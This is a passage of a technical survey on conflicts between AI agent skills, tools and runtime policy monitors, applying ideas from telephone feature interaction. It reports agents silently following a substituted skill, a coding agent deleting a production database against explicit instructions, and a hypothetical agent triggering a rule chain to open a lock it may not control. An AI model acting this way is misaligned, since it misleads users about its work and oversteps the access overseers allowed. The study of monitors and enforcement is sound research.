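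The labels are also uncertain. They are public, but the paper doesn't explain who assigned them, and reasonable people could disagree about some. For example, the paper treats a grow light that turns on below 200 lux (a measure of brightness) and off above 800 lux as harmless, because the two rules can never fire together. Chi and colleagues describe nearly the same pair, with thresholds of 30 and 50 lux, as a loop that makes the lights flash. Either label could be right, depending on the lamp and where it hangs. If the lamp is bright enough at the sensor to pass the upper threshold, it will switch itself off and on in the dark.

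A simulated building has no such uncertainty because its designers decide what affects what. In a real apartment, somebody has to notice that the vacuum passes the sensor and update the graph after moving the furniture. Device testing like that of Ding and colleagues could supply some of these facts for SHACR's graph, although the owner would have to let the system switch appliances on and off.

### Rules do not plan

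Researchers tested formal checking more broadly on home automation than in the published telephone studies. They automatically extracted models from well over a hundred real apps and found conflicts that would have been hard to spot by hand. This was possible only because each app's possible actions were fixed before it ran.

The tools had difficulty where that wasn't true. Chi and colleagues left out 36 of the 182 apps in the SmartThings collection because these apps let outside programs control the devices, so the rules were not in the apps' code. HomeGuard also could not handle an attack in which a developer changes an app after release. The delivery assistant from the running example would pose both problems because neither its actions nor its model is fixed. The focus automation is an ordinary trigger-condition-action rule that any of these tools could represent.

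Fixed rules may behave differently when something less predictable acts alongside them. *From Ideal to Real* (2026) simulated a smart home and measured how often it broke a set of safety policies. Violations were rare when the rules ran without human behavior, but using language models to play the residents exposed problems that had not appeared when the rules ran alone. The simulated residents were meant to be erratic, so they are only a rough substitute for an agent trying to complete a task.

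An agent could also trigger a chain of rules on purpose. Suppose a user asks an agent to let a visitor in, and the agent is allowed to control the vacuum but not the lock. If it can look up the home's rules, it might work out that starting the vacuum will open the door. Ding and colleagues considered burglars who use harmless devices to reach sensitive ones like this. An agent could do the same with no bad intent, so a chain that would rarely occur by accident could happen whenever it was useful.

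## Measured conflicts among skills and tools installed in one agent

Unlike a home automation rule, which does the same thing each time it runs, an agent decides during the run which of its installed skills to follow. In 2026, several research groups measured what happens when an agent has two skills that do the same job. In these studies, a single model chooses between two sets of instructions or reads both. In Zave's sum, the agent is the base and its skills are the features. The studies do not cover several independent agents changing the same calendar, as in the double booking at 14:30.

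### How an agent chooses a skill

An agent starts with only the names and short descriptions of its skills, and reads a skill's full instructions after choosing it. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), a post by Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, describes a further stage in which the model opens files or scripts that the instructions refer to, as it needs them. Loading in stages saves space in the model's context, the text it can draw on while it works, but the model has to choose between similar skills before reading the instructions of either. Yan and colleagues point out that in Claude Code this choice is based on a few hundred characters per skill. According to Anthropic's documentation, a loaded skill stays in the context for the rest of the session, so a skill opened for one task may still affect the next.

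OpenAI's coding agent Codex similarly limits its list of skills to about 2% of the context, according to OpenAI's *Agent Skills*. If a user installs many skills, Codex first shortens their descriptions, and with very large collections it may leave some skills off the list and show a warning. Installing one skill can therefore shorten another's description before the model has chosen any skill, a small case of resource contention.

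### Similar skills in public projects

*One Skill Too Many*, published in October 2026, is the most detailed study of such conflicts so far. Yan and colleagues collected the complete file lists of 20,947 public code repositories and worked out which skills Claude Code would load in each. They then paired each installed skill with similar skills from the same project or from other authors, which gave 822,109 candidate pairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra classified a sample of 3,754 pairs, and in 1,639 of them it judged that both skills did the same job.

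From this sample, the researchers estimate that 23.5% of installed skills already have a competing skill in the same project. The figure was 37% in projects that had copied a whole collection of skills and 19% in other projects. These figures are probably too low, because public repositories rarely show the skills and plugins that developers add for themselves, and because the judge looked at only the most similar candidate for each skill. For nearly two in three installed skills, a user could add another author's published skill for the same job.

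The experiments used 312 of the confirmed pairs. To measure what a user loses when a rival skill, B, is added alongside skill A, the researchers listed each skill's *core functions*. A core function is a requirement that appears word for word in the skill's text, is checkable in the output, and would usually not be met by a competent model without the skill. The *fidelity* of a run is the share of A's first three applicable core functions that the run fulfills. A core function is exclusive to A if B does not contain the same requirement. Of the applicable core functions, 73% were exclusive.

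In one pair, a project skill called "checkpoint" saves a note about unfinished work and forbids any change to git, the system that stores versions of the code. With only this skill installed, the model Haiku 4.5 wrote the note and made no changes to git. With a similar skill also installed, the model used that one instead, recorded the unfinished work in git, and did not identify which skill it had followed. The model completed the task in both runs.

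This is *substitution*, in which the agent uses B instead of A. In *interference*, the agent uses A but the result still changes, for example because B's instructions alter what the agent does. Yan and colleagues told the two apart by recording every file the agent opened and every command it ran. They compared these conditions:

| Condition | Pairs | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 312 | 935 |
| B alone | 312 | 936 |
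| A and B | 312 | 934 |
| A and an unrelated skill | 312 | 935 |
| A and B, listed in the opposite order | 312 | 936 |
| A in the project, B with the same name in the user's personal folder | 81 | 243 |
| A in the project, B with the same name in a plugin | 81 | 243 |
| A and B, with and without a guard | 119 | 670 |
| Repeats to check consistency | 224 | 536 |

There were 6,368 runs in all. Each of the first seven conditions ran once per pair on each of three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5). The guard test and the repeats covered only some combinations of pair and model. Every run of a pair used the same request and starting files. The request described the job but never named a skill.

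### What the installed skill lost

With only A installed, the agent used it in about 70% of runs. With B also installed, it used A in about 50%, a fall of 19.9 percentage points. Task completion was 1.9 points higher with both installed (95% confidence interval −1.0 to 4.9), so it may not have changed.

Fidelity fell by 2.6 points, while use fell by almost 20. Fidelity had less room to fall because many of the requirements overlap and a model sometimes meets one by chance. It was 57.3% with A alone and 46.3% with B alone, so even replacing A with B would have lowered it by only 11 points. The loss was 5.6 points on the core functions exclusive to A, with no measurable change on those that B also requires.

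The unrelated skill shows how much of this comes from having one more skill of any kind. It lowered the use of A by 5.9 points and left fidelity almost unchanged. The fall in use can be broken down further:

| Skills used in the run | A alone | A and B | A and an unrelated skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with or without the other | 69.7% | 49.9% | 63.9% |
| Only the other skill | – | 12.1% | 0.1% |
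| Neither | 30.3% | 38.0% | 36.0% |

Installing another skill alongside A, whichever skill it is, increases the share of runs in which the agent uses no skill. The additional effect of a rival skill is mostly that the agent uses it instead of A in 12.1% of runs.

Yan and colleagues also broke down the lost fidelity by which skills a run used. Runs that used only B accounted for 36% of it, runs that used neither skill for 45%, and runs that used A for 20%. By these figures, substitution does more harm than interference. This breakdown is less reliable than the totals, though, because nobody randomized which skills a run opened. Runs that used A will tend to look better than runs of the same pair that skipped it, so the 20% may understate interference.

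### Location, order and disclosure

When both skills had the same name, B's location had a large effect on which one the model used. Claude Code hides a project's skill if the user has a personal skill with the same name, and putting B in the personal folder lowered the use of A by 35 points. In 29.2% of these runs, however, the model still found A's files in the project directory and read them. When B was in a plugin, Claude Code listed both skills, and the model used B in only 2.9% of runs.

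Reversing the order of the list changed the use of A by only 0.6 points, within the margin of error. The reversal required adding one character to the front of B's name, and this name change had a larger effect (4.4 points) than the order.

Users would seldom learn of a substitution from the agent. B replaced A in 113 runs with both skills installed in the project. In the final replies from those runs, the agent named the skill only once (0.9%) and never mentioned that two suitable skills existed or asked the user to choose. Yan and colleagues cite a public issue report in which a developer asked for a project's self-improvement skill, but a personal copy with the same name ran instead and worked on an unrelated repository. The developer noticed only after reading the output.

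Similar results on Codex suggest that Claude Code is not the sole cause. On Codex, with three OpenAI models and 193 pairs, a rival lowered the use of A by 18.2 points, compared with 20.1 points on Claude Code for the same pairs. Fidelity on the first three exclusive functions fell by 3.4 points on Codex and 4.6 on Claude Code. Task completion did not fall on either platform.

### A guard at the first read

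In 79 combinations of skill pair and model, the agent opened A first under one list order and B first under the other. The runs were otherwise nearly alike, and opening B first lowered fidelity on A's exclusive functions by 9.4 points. The loss was 22.1 points for Haiku 4.5, while Opus 5 had no loss, probably because it often read both skills.

In 97% of the runs that opened B first, the agent had not yet changed any file when it did so. That leaves a moment in which software can step in cheaply. Yan and colleagues built a guard from a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each action:

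1. The agent tries to open B while it has not yet read A.
2. The hook refuses and tells the model to use A. It does not mention any of A's core functions.
3. Once the agent is using A, the hook continues to refuse B.

The test of the guard covered the 187 combinations in which a model had opened B first in the main experiment. Each was run with and without the hook, in random order. After a refusal, the model switched to A in 96% of cases. Across all runs in this test, fidelity on A's exclusive functions rose by 9.1 points with the hook. Where the model tried to open B first both with and without the hook, fidelity rose by 17.8 points, to the level of runs that had opened A first. Task completion did not change significantly.

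Because the hook was randomized, it gives stronger evidence than the earlier comparison did that the first read causes the loss. In telephone terms, the hook detects and resolves the conflict on-line in one step. But someone had to specify which skill was A, since the hook can't determine which of two skills the user would want. It also protects A by giving up everything B offers, and it does nothing in runs where the agent opens no skill.

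### Runs without any skill, and other limits

Even with no competing skill installed, the agent ignored skill A in 30.3% of runs, although every request was for the task A handles. A user who relies on a skill to forbid changes to git therefore cannot count on it, even before installing a second skill.

*Lost in Implicit Routing* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) found the same weakness. It gave agents 82 tasks and the skills needed for them, then added irrelevant skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the share of needed skills that the agents loaded fell from 73.6% to 27.4%, and the share of runs in which they loaded no skill rose from 9.3% to 51.6%. They seldom loaded a wrong skill instead. When the same models only had to select skills from the same library, without doing the task, they found 73.9% of the needed ones. This suggests that they could recognize relevant skills but often failed to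 look for them while doing the task.

Performance declines with much smaller collections too. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested libraries of up to 30 skills and found that most of the decline had already happened at ten. In most failed runs, the agent again called no skill. Some of the 19.9-point fall therefore comes from a general tendency not to open skills, rather than from competition between them. The comparison with an unrelated skill is the best available way to separate the two effects.

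A second limit of *One Skill Too Many* is its reliance on language models. GPT-6 Astra judged which skills did the same job, extracted the core functions, wrote the requests and scored most of the results. Scripts evaluated 327 of the 921 primary core functions, and the model evaluated the other 594. Two of the researchers checked random samples by hand. Their agreement with the model ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The paper's threshold is 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. Agreement on whether two skills do the same job was 0.72, so the one-in-four estimate is tentative.

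However, the model's judgments probably did not create the main effect. The loss was 4.2 points on the core functions that scripts evaluated and 1.2 points on those that the model judged. If the model's judgments had created the loss, it should have been larger on the functions the model judged.

The runs are also less typical because the researchers raised Claude Code's limit on the length of the skill list so that the model could see both skills' descriptions. Under the default limit, 95.8% of the lists shown to Opus 5 with both skills installed would have lost at least one of the two descriptions. Many users will have the default setting, and their agents may choose with even less information.

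### When the agent reads both skills

If the trouble were only that agents open the wrong file, loading both files would solve it. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, tested this by putting two complete skills into the model's context and instructing it to follow every rule of both. They wrote 16 pairs of skills for jobs such as commit messages (the notes that describe a change to code), bug reports and database queries. Each skill has six rules, which a small program can check, and one worked example. The rules are of four kinds:

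| Kind of rule | Rules per skill | In the commit-message pair |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 1 | one skill starts the subject with a type such as "fix:", the other with a ticket number |
| Shared | 1 | both ask for a line that states whether someone has tested the change |
| Entangled | 1 | both want a certain line at the end, which works if the lines are in the right order |
| Exclusive | 3 | one asks for a line about risk, the other for a line about how to undo the change |

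For each pair, the researchers named one skill as primary, and its rule should win where the two skills contradict each other. A perfect output follows ten rules: all six from the primary skill, including the shared rule, plus the other skill's three exclusive rules and its entangled rule. The researchers wrote a sample output for every case to prove that one output could follow all ten.

The tests covered seven models, from small open ones to Qwen3-235B and GPT-4.1. With one skill loaded, the models followed 93 to 99% of its rules. With two skills for the same job, they followed 61 to 62% of each skill's rules on average. Adding an unrelated skill instead made no difference, so the longer text didn't cause the drop.

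The contradiction explains little of this, since it affects only one rule in six. Depending on the model, 45 to 78% of outputs followed all three of one skill's exclusive rules and none of the other's three. The paper calls this *takeover*. In the commit-message case, the small model Qwen3-4B followed all six rules of the ticket-number skill but only the shared rule from the other skill, even though it could have added the line about risk without breaking any rule.

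Most of the takeover came from the worked examples. Each example shows an output that follows only its own skill, and the models copied the format. When only one skill kept its example, that skill accounted for 67 to 93% of the takeovers on five of six models. When both files ended with the same example, written to satisfy both skills, takeover fell to between 1 and 15%. Some takeover remained even when the researchers removed the examples and every interacting rule, so two skills can interfere with each other without conflicting rules.

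The order of the skills often decided which one won. The skill listed first won 77% of takeovers on GPT-4.1 but only 3% on Phi-4-mini. This is consistent with the small effect of order in Claude Code because the tests differed. Yan and colleagues reordered short descriptions from which the model chose, while here the model was given the full text of both skills.

Razmara and colleagues compared several remedies. For the two strongest models they tested, the results were:

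| Remedy | Achievable rules followed: Qwen3-235B | GPT-4.1 | Fully correct outputs: Qwen3-235B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 59% | 1% | 1% |
| An instruction that the primary skill has priority | 71% | 63% | 9% | 0% |
| An instruction to apply both skills | 88% | 89% | 22% | 21% |
| One file that lists all the rules, without examples | 86% | 90% | 19% | 30% |
| Two files, each ending with an example that follows both | 96% | 90% | 76% | 60% |
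| One merged file, written by Claude Opus 5.5 | 99% | 99% | 91% | 94% |

Following only the primary skill already gives 60%, so the priority instruction achieved little. It specified which skill should take priority in a conflict, but most of the rules the models dropped didn't conflict with anything. When instructed to apply both skills, these two models followed the rules they had dropped, but they still broke the rules that needed careful arrangement.

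The merged file was the only remedy that came close to perfect on all seven models. Its quality depended on who wrote it, and when the models merged the skills themselves, they followed 71 to 95% of the achievable rules. Some of the difference came from how well the models identified which rules interact. Claude Opus 5.5 classified all 48 interacting pairs of rules correctly, while the other models classified between 2 and 39 correctly. A larger part came from the worked example at the end of the file, which helped only when it satisfied both skills.

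Merging avoids the guard's main drawback because it keeps B's compatible rules. But someone has to know in advance that the two skills do the same job, decide which rule to keep wherever they contradict each other, and presumably repeat the merge whenever either skill changes. The guard requires only the names of the two skills, and it would also suit a case where the other skill is unwanted, such as an outdated personal copy.

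The two studies differ in ways that make their numbers hard to compare:

| | Yan and colleagues | Razmara and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | real ones from public projects | written for the test |
| Who opens the skill files | the agent, if it chooses | nobody; both are already in the context |
| Work | coding tasks with many steps | one short text, such as a bug report |
| Scored against | requirements of A | rules of both skills |
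| Conflict that dominates | substitution | interference, in the form of takeover |

The invented skills probably exaggerate the effect. They are mostly strict rules about format, and each includes an example that encourages the model to use its format. The models that followed the skills were also much less capable than the best models of late 2026. Still, there is some evidence that real skills interfere with each other too. Razmara and colleagues reanalyzed the published results of *One Skill Too Many* and found that Claude Code runs that used both skills met A's exclusive requirements about 8 percentage points less often than the matching runs with A alone. The runs were not randomly assigned to open one skill or both, so the figure is only suggestive, but it supports the suspicion that the 20% share attributed to interference is too low.

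### Tools with the same name

Agents also use tools, such as functions that search the web or send messages. Many of these tools come from servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, and a user can connect servers whose makers don't know of each other. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025) defines *tool-space interference* as cases where reasonable tools or agents do worse together than apart. The term is narrower than Zave's definition of a feature interaction because it includes only harmful effects.

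The post illustrates the idea with a plausible but hypothetical example involving Magentic-One, a team of agents that Microsoft built. If a user added GitHub's own tools to it, the team would have three ways to work with code stored on GitHub: a browser, the command line and the new tools. Switching to another version of the code in the browser would not switch it on the command line, so the agents could have conflicting information about which version they were editing.

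For its survey, Microsoft Research started servers from two public registries and examined 1,470 of them. It found 775 tools whose names collided. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers. Many other names differed only slightly, such as "web_search", "websearch" and "search_web". Most servers offered four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256.

These are counts of conditions that might cause trouble. The survey did not connect colliding servers to one agent and measure whether it performed worse. Its figures for harm, such as a performance drop of up to 85% for some models given many tools, come from other work. Yan and colleagues reconstructed which skills people install together, but the survey did not do this for servers.

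The effect of a name collision depends on the software around the model. According to the post, one of OpenAI's programming kits stops with an error, and Claude Code avoids the problem by adding a unique prefix to each tool's name. The code editor Cursor also added prefixes, but *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that they did not help. If two servers each offered a tool called "send_email", Cursor ran the one that came first in its list, even when the model had correctly selected the other.

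Tools that share a name don't necessarily do the same job. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 servers at random from one part of the registry and managed to start 195, which offered 2,766 tools in total. No two tools from different servers had nearly the same name and description. The comparison relied on shared words, so it would miss tools that do the same thing but are described in different words. Still, the result suggests that many of the 32 "search" tools may search different things. If so, the danger is that the agent calls the wrong one, rather than that one replaces another unnoticed.

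In *Tool-space Interference*, a talk on the same survey, Easterbrook and Payne advise server makers to offer few tools, give them distinctive names, and publish which models and agents they tested. This should reduce confusion, but no maker can foresee which other servers a user will connect.

### How a completed task hides a lost feature

Most tests of agents check whether the task succeeded. In *One Skill Too Many*, such a test would have rated the second skill as harmless, because either skill could finish the job. The central test from telephony instead checks whether each feature still has its own property after the two are combined. Both skills can complete the task, so a test of task success can pass even if the first skill never runs.

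Success rates can also fail to show that an agent has stopped loading a skill. When Liu and colleagues added 100 irrelevant skills, the share of needed skills that the model GLM-5 loaded fell by 24.6 points. Its success rate fell only from 57.3% to 56.1%, because it solved many of the tasks without those skills.

The damage sometimes shows up in task success rates. In *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, Song and Wei (2026) expanded small sets of helpful skills to a library of 202, and the success rate fell by 21 points. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, notes that they had selected cases in which every original skill was known to raise the success rate, so the figure does not describe a typical library. The result is still consistent with the others, because losing a skill makes a task fail if the agent can't do the task without it, but not if the skill supplies a house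 style or a safety rule. Yan and colleagues estimate that skills of the second kind make up more than half of the pairs that can conflict.

Suppose the delivery assistant has a skill with two household rules: never book a slot before 9:00, and always write the courier's number in the calendar entry. The user then installs a retailer's skill for booking deliveries. A test that only checks for a delivery in the calendar would pass no matter which skill the assistant followed. It would be better to write down the household rules before any run, then compare how the assistant behaves with the household skill alone, with both skills, and with the household skill and an unrelated one. Each setup would need several runs, because an agent may choose differently the next time.

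*SkillCoach* (Zhu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) scores how well an agent selects skills and how well it follows their steps, separately from whether its final answer is right. When the library included distracting skills, Gemini 3.1 Pro's selection score fell from 98 to 78, although it still followed the steps well. A tester could detect that kind of failure from a log of which skills the agent opened, and could have caught the run that changed git against the project's rule in the same way. The log would not show a takeover, in which the agent reads both skills but leaves out half of what they ask for, so the tester has to check the output against each skill's rules to find one.

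## Whether formal methods fit agents directed by natural language

A tester can check an agent's output against each skill's rules only after somebody has listed the rules. The telephone tools also needed such a list. Felty and Namjoshi's program could compare two features because each came with a file of properties. Using such tools on agents would require a substitute for that file.

### What the telephone methods assume

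The central test in telephony asks whether F₁ ⊕ F₂ keeps the properties that F₁ and F₂ had separately. It rests on four assumptions, which automations meet much better than skills or agents do:

| Assumption | Automation | Skill | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature has a specification | yes, the rule itself | prose, sometimes with scripts | a request in prose, plus descriptions of its tools |
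| Finitely many states can model its behavior | yes, apart from physical effects | no, because a model interprets it | not its reasoning, but possibly its tool calls |
| Somebody knows every installed feature | usually the owner | partly, since copies can sit in several folders | partly, since the maker can change the agent remotely |
| The way features combine is fixed | mostly | no | no |

Telephony did not fully meet these assumptions either. Calder and colleagues describe working telephone systems as badly documented. They review two development processes that include a stage for finding interactions, one from Bellcore and one from a European project. Both are meant for a company that controls how it develops its services. A phone's owner does not control how the makers of its programs develop them, and those makers have the same commercial reasons as telephone suppliers to keep their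 specifications private.

The second assumption fails because of scale. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token texts, far more than the 10²⁰ telephone states that were already too many to search.

The fourth assumption is the least obvious. When an agent has two skills, the model performs the ⊕ operation that joins them, and it may join them differently in each run. In the skill tests described earlier, the result could depend on which file the agent opened first or which file contained a worked example. Automations can be unpredictable too, as Chi and colleagues found when two rules sent opposite commands to a window. But two rules can run in only a few orders, so a model checker can try them all.

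### Specifying the calls instead of the reasoning

An agent often changes shared state through a *typed tool call*, a request with a fixed name and defined parameters, such as "create event" in AppFunctions. An engineer can specify when that call is allowed and what it does to the calendar without modeling the agent's reasoning.

Such a model can represent an agent as a caller that may make any permitted call at any time, just as Miller and Calder use an abstract component to represent the remaining telephone subscribers.

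Such a model can be small. For the double booking at 14:30, the calendar slot has four possible values (free, delivery, meeting, or both) and each agent's latest reading has three (not yet read, free, or taken), which gives at most 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 states. A model checker would quickly find the path to the double booking, in which both agents read the slot as free before either writes to it.

Now suppose the calendar app checks whether a slot is free and writes to it in a single step, refusing the write if the slot is taken. The search can no longer reach "both". This result holds whichever language models the agents use, even after either model is updated, as long as every change goes through the app. The designers of S-Bus, a protocol for shared state covered in a later section, also used a model checker.

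However, a monitor that blocks calls can only prevent actions. For the property "whenever an event is on, Do Not Disturb is on", it can stop programs from turning the setting off during an event, but some program still has to turn it on when the event begins. The focus automation does so every time. If an agent had that job, whether the setting was turned on would depend on the agent's model.

### What the calls leave out

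Agents do not always act through typed calls. Through Android's Computer Control, an agent sends taps and swipes, so a monitor would have to work out from the screen what a tap will do. Commands on a computer are similarly hard to interpret because one command can start a script that reads files and contacts servers. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by running each command in a disposable layer over the file system. It records what the command does, translates that into actions such as "copy" or "upload", and makes the changes permanent only if the rules allow them.

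A more serious objection is that a valid call can still be wrong. When the calendar agent moves Wednesday's delivery to Thursday, nothing in the call shows that the user will be out on Thursday. That information is only in the user's request, if anywhere. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that end users' rules generally stay in prose and depend on the model to follow them, while developers' rules are enforced by programs independent of the model.

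*From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls the first arrangement "Pretty Please" enforcement and attributes to it an incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after being clearly told to change nothing. Ordinary access control could have prevented the deletion, because "no changes to this database" is easy to express as a rule about calls, unlike "don't inconvenience the courier."

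Detecting conflicts off-line is also less informative when agents plan at run time. If an agent may make any permitted call, almost any two agents that can write to the same calendar might conflict. A tool would flag nearly every such pair, which people could already guess from the list of permissions. Testing narrows down the flagged pairs only a little, because the same request can lead to different calls next time.

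The case for using formal methods with these agents is therefore strongest for races and for actions that should never happen. It is weaker for goal conflicts, because someone must first express the goals in a form that a program can compare.

### SkillFusion: from prose to a merged skill

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillFusion*, try to do this for skills. Their system merges several skills into one before any task begins. Razmara and colleagues had already found that a carefully merged file worked better than two separate ones. SkillFusion automates the merge and records which original instruction each new one came from. It works in five steps:

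1. **Extract constraints.** A language model splits each skill into single requirements. Each requirement becomes a record c = (τ, δ, σ), where τ is its type (format, behavior, tool, priority or style), δ is its text, and σ is its scope, meaning when it applies. The model also looks for requirements implied by the skill's scripts.
2. **Select pairs.** The system keeps pairs from different skills that have the same type and overlapping scopes. It then brings back some of the excluded pairs, such as those whose type or scope was uncertain or whose wording is very similar.
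3. **Classify.** The model labels each pair a hard conflict (incompatible actions), a soft conflict (competing preferences), redundant or compatible, and gives a confidence score.
4. **Verify.** If the confidence is below 0.65, a second prompt tells the model to reexamine the pair skeptically. Fixed rules then choose between the two verdicts.
5. **Merge.** For a hard conflict, the system writes a condition that separates the two cases or, if their scopes don't differ, sets a priority. For a soft conflict, it writes one requirement and checks it against both originals. It removes duplicates, shortens the text and writes a new description so that agents can find the skill.

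Suppose the delivery assistant's household skill forbids slots before 9:00 and a retailer's skill recommends the earliest slot. SkillFusion might classify this as a soft conflict and write "take the earliest slot from 9:00 onward". But if step 1 labels one instruction "behavior" and the other "priority", the basic filter in step 2 will exclude the pair.

The model extracted 160 requirements from five public spreadsheet skills, giving 9,488 pairs across skills. The system examined 1,800 of these pairs and found 3 hard conflicts, 190 soft conflicts and 10 redundant pairs. Most of the problems it found were competing preferences, which a search for logical contradictions would miss.

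Huang and colleagues compared SkillFusion's merged skills with those from a simpler method, in which a model rewrites the combined text, criticizes its draft and revises it. The success rate with SkillFusion was 4.8 percentage points higher on spreadsheet tasks, 4.0 points higher on web tasks and 3.8 points higher on software tasks. Its advantage over unmerged skills was much larger when there were many requirements. In a test with four artificial coding skills, increasing the total from 20 to 140 requirements lowered success from 71% to 28% with unmerged skills, but only from 83% to 71% with SkillFusion. On the software tasks, however, choosing the best single skill for each task in hindsight beat the merged skill.

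### What is lost when a model extracts the rules

Huang and colleagues tested SkillFusion's conflict detection on 300 pairs of requirements that people had labeled, 60 of them incompatible. The last two columns below come from separate tests on artificial coding skills.

| Pairs the system examines | Conflicts found (of 60) | False alarms (of 240) | Original requirements kept | Coding tasks solved |
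|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type and overlapping scope | 36 | 5 | 88% | 77.3% |
| Those plus the reconsidered pairs | 50 | 9 | 90% | 79.9% |
| All pairs | 55 | 24 | 72% | 78.7% |

When the system examined every pair, it found the most conflicts but kept the fewest original requirements. Huang and colleagues think the extra false alarms led it to change instructions that had been fine. A false alarm in telephony mostly wastes an engineer's time, but here it can damage a working skill, because the same system that detects a conflict also rewrites the text.

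The basic filter missed 24 conflicts, 14 of them because of mistakes about type or scope in step 1. The second look recovered nine of those 14. In the telephone study, people wrote the properties and a separate program compared them. In SkillFusion, one model (DeepSeek-V3.2) extracts the requirements, judges the pairs and checks the merged text, so it can repeat the same misreading at every stage.

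The scores may also miss some losses. The merged spreadsheet skill kept 147 of the 160 extracted requirements, or 92%, but any requirement the model failed to extract would not be counted. The reported margins of error cover repeated use of one merged skill, so they don't show how much a second merge of the same files would differ. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is mostly pairwise, a weakness it shares with most telephone studies.

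Even a perfect merge would produce another skill written in prose, and the tests by Yan and colleagues showed that an agent might not open it. A rule is binding only if a program outside the model enforces it.

### Checking calls while the agent runs

*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) converts a written company policy into rules that a small program applies before each tool call. A rule either forbids a call while some condition holds or blocks it until the condition holds. People list the possible conditions in advance, and a language model matches the sentences of the policy to them. The program accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so an agent can't get past a rule by claiming that the user approved something.

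The model's first attempts at writing rules were often unusable. Of 79 candidate rules for an airline, 29 had structural defects. In a retail policy, the model turned "authenticate the user" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the authentication tools, until the user was authenticated. The compiler can repair such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools.

Errors of meaning are harder to detect. A telephone company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The resulting rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is when they are appropriate. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying old conversations and finding that the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

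FORGE, the system that Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe, can express more. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph that shows which events may have influenced which others. Its rules are in Datalog, a logic language developed for database queries. One example reads:

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).

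This rule blocks action *a* if it sends something to an outsider and both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it, whether directly or through several agents. A similar rule could block changes to a meeting unless the user's approval was among the events that led to the request. That would restore some of the intent that programs lose when they pass requests along.

| | NOMOS | FORGE |
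|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | microseconds | under 1 millisecond (median) |
| Safety result | share of changes that broke airline policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% | successful attacks fell from 14.1% to 0.9% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, without and with the rules | 79.2% and 70.8% (banking) | 83.7% and 62.5% (banking, messaging, travel and office work) |

The columns come from different models and tests, so they don't show which system is better. The NOMOS loss on ordinary tasks might be chance, since there were only 16, but FORGE's rules prevented the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. On airline tasks without attacks, however, FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5%, partly because agents could correct themselves after a refusal.

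The 66.3% figure depends on how one interprets the airline's written policy. Under a more permissive reading of its rule about user confirmation, 36.8% of the unguarded agent's changes broke the policy. The agent also made fewer changes with NOMOS active (116 instead of 353).

### When the rules have several authors

The rules that guard an agent are also features that can interact. In *AgentSpec* (2025), each rule closely resembles a home automation, with a trigger, conditions and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. Yu and colleagues report that two of their rules can each pass every check and still deadlock together, because each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. For example, one maker's rule might forbid contacting a courier before reading the calendar, while another maker's rule forbids reading the calendar until the courier has confirmed.

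Formal methods developed for telephone systems can handle this problem. The rules that constrain agents have exact specifications, a limited set of conditions and a fixed way of combining, and the monitor has the complete list of them. A model checker could therefore find the deadlock before any agent ran. These methods may be more useful for checking such rules than for checking the agents themselves.

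Neither evaluation tested this with independent authors. NOMOS enforced one policy at a time. FORGE applied a single policy to all five specialized agents in a medical research system. The system made 40 unauthorized database queries in 15 trials without FORGE, and none with it. Baracaldo considers the focus on a single policy a general weakness of current tools, since real applications have to follow several overlapping policies at once.

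*Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, with a prototype that lets the people who write the rules give one rule priority over another. A compliance office's permission to export data can then override a company-wide ban. The prototype made decisions in under 10 milliseconds, but the paper demonstrates the method with examples and doesn't measure its accuracy. Someone also needs the authority to set the priorities, which is easier to arrange in a company than among competing app makers.

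FORGE and Tether both let any applicable denial override permission. This is safe for preventing leaks but does not settle a conflict between goals. Suppose the focus automation's maker forbids turning Do Not Disturb off during a meeting, and the delivery assistant's maker forbids turning it on while a courier is due. If the meeting starts first, Do Not Disturb is already on, and the first rule keeps it on. If the courier's delivery window opens first, it is still off, and the second rule keeps it off. The order of the two events decides the outcome, although neither maker intended that.

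### What a proof covers

Sistla and colleagues used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove several properties of Tether's rule language. Adding permissive rules can't cancel a denial, and the order of the rules makes no difference. These theorems concern the decision about a given action in a given state. They don't cover which action comes first or whether the outcome is sensible, so they are consistent with the Do Not Disturb example.

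The rest of the system depends on other kinds of evidence:

| Question | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|
| Does a denial stand when someone adds more permissive rules? | proof |
| Did the monitor correctly identify what a command did? | randomized tests and cautious assumptions |
| Does every relevant action pass through the monitor? | the engineering of the particular system |
| Does the rule express what the user wanted? | its author's judgment, or a model's if a model translated it |
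| What will the agent do after a refusal? | the agent's model |

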